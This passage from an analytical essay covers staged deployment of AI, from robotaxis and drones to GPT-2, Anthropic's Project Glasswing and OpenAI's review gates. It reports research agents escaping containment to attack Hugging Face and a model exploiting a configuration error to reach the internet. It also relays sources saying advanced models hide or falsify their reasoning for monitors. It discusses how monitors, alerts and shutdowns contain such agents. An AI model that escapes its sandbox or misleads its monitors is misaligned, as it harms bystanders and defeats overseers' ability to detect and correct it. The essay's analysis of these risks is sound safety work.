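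Zipline and the mines are even harder to compare with the taxis, because the machines do different tasks and fail in different ways. A drone might lose power over a hillside, while a taxi might misjudge a cyclist. Zipline's work in Rwanda shows that a developer can start by serving people in great need and end with a large commercial business. We don't know how many others tried the same route and ran out of money, because drone companies that close after one grant rarely publish their flight logs.

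Even for Cruise, the best-documented failure, the crash rate is unknown. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving its vehicles but couldn't find out how far they had driven. The study implies that human drivers have about four such crashes per million miles, or 50 in 12.5 million miles. Cruise's crash rate would be half the human rate if its vehicles had driven 25 million miles, and about double it if they had driven six million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have. It can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't show which of them crashed more often.

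IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting both crashes and mileage. A state could do part of this now by requiring companies to report monthly mileage as a condition of their permits, and by publishing the figures so that they remain available if a company closes.

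## Choosing first users for general-purpose models

When Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones, the company took them off freeways and left them running in cities. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't restrict it by physical setting in this way, because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes, and people can reach it from anywhere with an internet connection. The developer therefore defines the first deployment mainly by choosing who may use the model, for which tasks and with what permissions.

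Estimating exposure is harder too, because the list of possible failures has no obvious end. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but that methods for doing so are immature and most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. If customers can add any of ten tools, there are 1,024 combinations, and a model that is harmless with nine of the tools may be dangerous with the tenth. An agent's criticality, access and permissions therefore matter much more than where its user lives.

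### The usual order of widening

Developers tend to widen access in roughly the same order, though they sometimes merge or skip steps.

| Who has the model | What this step adds to exposure | What this step adds to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few researchers | An unfamiliar model, perhaps with no safeguards yet | Whether it shows dangerous skills in tests |
| All staff | The company's own code and data, and often the internet | How it behaves on long, real tasks |
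| Vetted partners | The partners' systems, and logins that someone could steal or share | Results from people who don't work for the developer |
| Paying developers | Products and customers that the model's maker never sees | Uses that nobody planned |
| The public | Anyone, including criminals and children | Rare failures and some effects on society |
| Anyone, through open weights | Copies that nobody can recall or monitor | What outsiders learn by taking the model apart |

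Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer cut off a user, switch the model off, or see what people are asking for, so it takes on the most exposure just as it loses its best source of evidence. Independent researchers learn more from open weights than from a chat window, but supervised access could give them much of that benefit.

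The steps can also differ for each use of a model. A company could let the public use it for ordinary programming but let only vetted security teams ask it to break into a test network. This is often better than launching everything on one date, provided the restrictions are hard to get around.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories. In February it published a small version and withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

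That record is hard to interpret because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or there may have been little to fear from GPT-2. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a commentary on the company's later policies, says the decision to withhold the model looked as much like a publicity stunt as a safety measure. By August, two computer scientists had built and published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI no longer controlled when the public got one.

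OpenAI also staged the release by model size, and it made the weights of each version public. If the May version had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have held back the August one, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people already had. A smaller model is a safe way to learn about a larger one only if the larger one has no dangerous skill that the smaller one lacks.

### Giving defenders a head start

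Seven years later, Anthropic staged a release by choosing which users got the model first. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. On April 7, 2026, the company started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

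Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Access then widened quickly. The table's June figure comes from an unofficial page, Mythos' *Project Glasswing*.

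| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | About 50 partners | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found |
| June 2 | About 200 organizations in more than 15 countries | |
| October | More vetted security teams, in three tiers of access | At least 129,000 flaws verified |
| Early November | | 37,966 findings in open-source software, with 217 marked as fixed |

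The low number of fixes is the disappointing part. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted the last row's figures from Anthropic's public record in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only about one finding in 175 was marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked that criticism and accepted only part of it. The public record covers flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, but not those that Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and quietly fixed. The total of 129,000 verified flaws comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If that total and the public record count flaws the same way, more than two thirds of the program's findings are missing from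 the record, and nobody outside the program can tell how many of those the partners have fixed.

Even so, the open-source figures are worrying, because much of the world's software depends on projects that a few volunteers maintain. Suppose a project receives 60 genuine reports and can repair six flaws a month. After a five-month head start, 30 flaws are still open. If the AI finds 120 flaws, 90 are still open, and the list is worth stealing. Doubling repairs to 12 a month would do much more good, since it would clear all 60 of the original flaws. False reports also use up the maintainers' time. VulnCheck notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

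In May, Anthropic acknowledged in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to shift its support toward those tasks. But in October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still described repair as the bottleneck. A developer planning a similar release should probably ask potential partners how many repairs they can make in a month, and pay for more maintainers before searching their code.

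### Who was left out, and for how long

All 11 outside launch partners are based in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies. It makes sense to start with organizations like these because one repair to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it. But they also have some of the best security teams in the world. A small hospital with one overworked technician needs help far more. It gained from the early months only if its suppliers fixed their products and the technician installed the updates. Anthropic wrote that its partners' methods should spread to "millions of organizations," but even after the June expansion the program had about 200.

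A larger first group would have added risk, since each new partner is another place where someone could steal a login or misuse the model. The hospital might also not have known what to do with a list of 400 flaws. One compromise would have been to include a few organizations that represent many small ones, such as a national agency that already helps hospitals with security.

The exact length of the head start is hard to determine because Anthropic controlled only its own model. In July, about three months after Glasswing began, experimental OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. On September 1, less than five months after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.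 OpenAI planned stronger safeguards for Astra's release, so criminals didn't simply get an unrestricted copy, and the defenders' advantage may have shrunk gradually.

Glasswing has changed accordingly. Its members now get a less restricted version of a generally available model, according to Mythos. Defenders no longer have the model to themselves, but they are allowed to do more with it than other users. That advantage could last longer than early access would, although it disappears if attackers get around the public version's restrictions or another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model.

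VulnCheck has also found 442 flaws whose public catalog entries credit Anthropic, and it knows of only two that attackers have used. This is mildly encouraging because it may mean that early repairs worked, but attackers may also have had easier flaws to use, or nobody may have noticed the attacks.

### Is internal use the low-exposure choice?

Keeping a new model inside the company seems cautious. The users are a small group of known employees who have signed contracts, and the company can revoke their access. A criminal would have to get into the building or the network to use the model.

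However, employees may use a stronger model, with weaker safeguards and wider permissions, than any customer would get. Suppose 3,000 employees each give a new model 50 tasks a day, while the public gives an older model 150 million tasks a day. The expected harm is the same if an employee's task is 1,000 times as dangerous as a public one. Nobody has measured that ratio, but an agent that can change a company's code and reach the internet could easily do more damage in one task than a chatbot does in writing many thousands of recipes and cover letters.

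The events of July 2026 show that a model can harm outsiders before it has any users. This account comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. The state alleges that hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside a research environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

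California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its public models' safeguards during experiments, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. Those cases could range from trivial to serious, and the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of tests. The attack itself is well established, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already cited it in August as a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had the same problem that year, when its supposedly sealed security tests also reached real systems.

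Hugging Face was a bystander in an experiment it didn't know about. The research environment met the definition of a first deployment setting as soon as the agents' actions had real consequences, although nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as one. Developers therefore need to assess exposure before training and testing as well as before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whatever the plans for releasing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on their most capable models.

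### A review before each step

On November 18, 2026 OpenAI described a rule that divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives the main terms:

- During research, the model trains without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's own models test the barriers by trying to escape, and if a model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
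- Before employees use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use it with the internet and company systems.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside organizations also test its most capable models.

The rule rightly treats the move to employee use as a serious increase in exposure, because that is when the model gets access to the internet and the company's systems. It also requires each step to produce evidence for the next. The steps are stage gates, so they can fail in the same ways as Utah's, and OpenAI has more reason than a state office does to let a model through. The company says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they could meet its safety standards. That is some evidence that the reviews have consequences, though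 outsiders can't tell what would make a model fail one.

OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If 300 agents each act every five seconds, they complete 2,100 actions in that time. This is a great improvement on the two and a half days the July attack lasted, but that attack went on because nobody at OpenAI noticed it, so the automatic alert probably matters more than the speed of the shutdown. The alert has already been useful. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after monitors detected one exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access.

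### The staff debate over unreleased models

Some people inside the companies would now stop at the second step. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the report is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people are on each side.

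Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing models, but its argument is sound on this point. Internal use removes most of the danger from criminals and careless customers, but it does nothing to stop a model from escaping or deceiving the people supervising it, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice.

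Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a year of internal use without reported problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because such a model can conceal its failures in a way that a drone or a scan reader can't.

The case for internal use is stronger when a company can share the results without sharing the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other people get the full benefit of the proof without using the model, and they can check each step themselves. Some of the people Mills spoke to want to extend this idea by having companies keep their strongest models and offer outsiders narrower products for science, mathematics or business. This would work less well for software, where a flaw can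 be much harder to find than a gap in a proof. It would also leave a few companies with sole control of the most capable systems, and outsiders would have to trust them to share the benefits.

### What experts think of staged deployment

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. One was to start with few users and applications, then widen access as monitoring gave more confidence in the model's safety. Experts who favored this approach said it reveals problems before full release, shows real effects on a smaller scale and gives developers time to adapt their safeguards. Several noted that it is normal practice in other industries.

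Others doubted that it would find the most important problems, because some risks appear only with many users or with more varied ones. For example, if vetted partners complete a million tasks without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below three in a million. But if the public gives the model a billion tasks a week, that could still mean up to 3,000 serious failures a week. A developer could reduce this risk by widening access in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and checking enough cases at each step before going further.

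Experts also warned that attackers could behave well, or stay away, until full release. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence about misuse, particularly if the developer chose the first users because they were trustworthy. The warning matters less when the purpose of staging is to gain time, since the months before attackers arrive are useful if someone uses them to make repairs. The Glasswing figures suggest that finding people to make those repairs is the hard part.

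Several experts noted that staged release wouldn't apply to open models, or would achieve less if the developer planned to publish the weights later. One mentioned unequal access, because the first users gain an advantage over everyone else. Another concern was that a trial could miss a major risk and give false assurance. These points are fair, but a developer that skips the early stages would miss the same risks and have more users when those risks appeared.

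Staged deployment was not among the survey's eight priority measures, which included outside audits before deployment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. That seems reasonable, because a small first group is of little use if nobody reports what goes wrong in it. However, only 76 of the 303 people invited to the survey took part, and about six of them worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, whereas in 2026 companies mostly staged their releases by their own rules.

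Vetting also has problems. Experts who were asked separately about checking customers' identities thought it could deter less skilled attackers but would do little against governments, and that it could shut out legitimate users. For example, a security researcher working alone in a poor country may find it harder to prove good intentions than a spy with a convincing company website.

### Harms that a small first setting can't limit

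Starting with few users limits harm when the harm grows with the number of users. A model that gives bad tax advice will do less harm with 50 users than with 50 million. Some harms from general-purpose models don't follow this pattern, and choosing the first users carefully is no substitute for preventing them.

One is a catastrophe that a single user could cause. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to make a biological weapon and kill a million people with it. A group of 50 unvetted users has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of including such a person, but the expected number of deaths is still 50, or one for each user. Vetting would lower the probability but not the possible death toll. A model that can give this kind of help needs reliable safeguards against doing so before anyone outside a secure laboratory uses it.

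A model with ten users is also as dangerous if stolen as one with a billion, because the thief can copy the weights as many times as they like. Having few users may even give the company a false sense of security if it protects the model according to how many people use it instead of what it can do.

An agent that gets onto the internet can also harm people who have no connection with its first users, as happened with Hugging Face. For agents with strong hacking skills, the number of first users matters much less than whether the barriers contain the agents and how soon someone notices if they escape.

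While it lasts, a small first setting does limit effects on elections, jobs or the way people get their news, but it can't reveal them. Fifty companies might use a model to screen job applicants for a year without visibly affecting the labor market. If 50,000 companies then adopt it, the same applicants might be rejected everywhere for the same bad reason. The developer could look for this early by sending identical applications to several of the first companies, and could limit how many employers in one industry use the model until the results are in.
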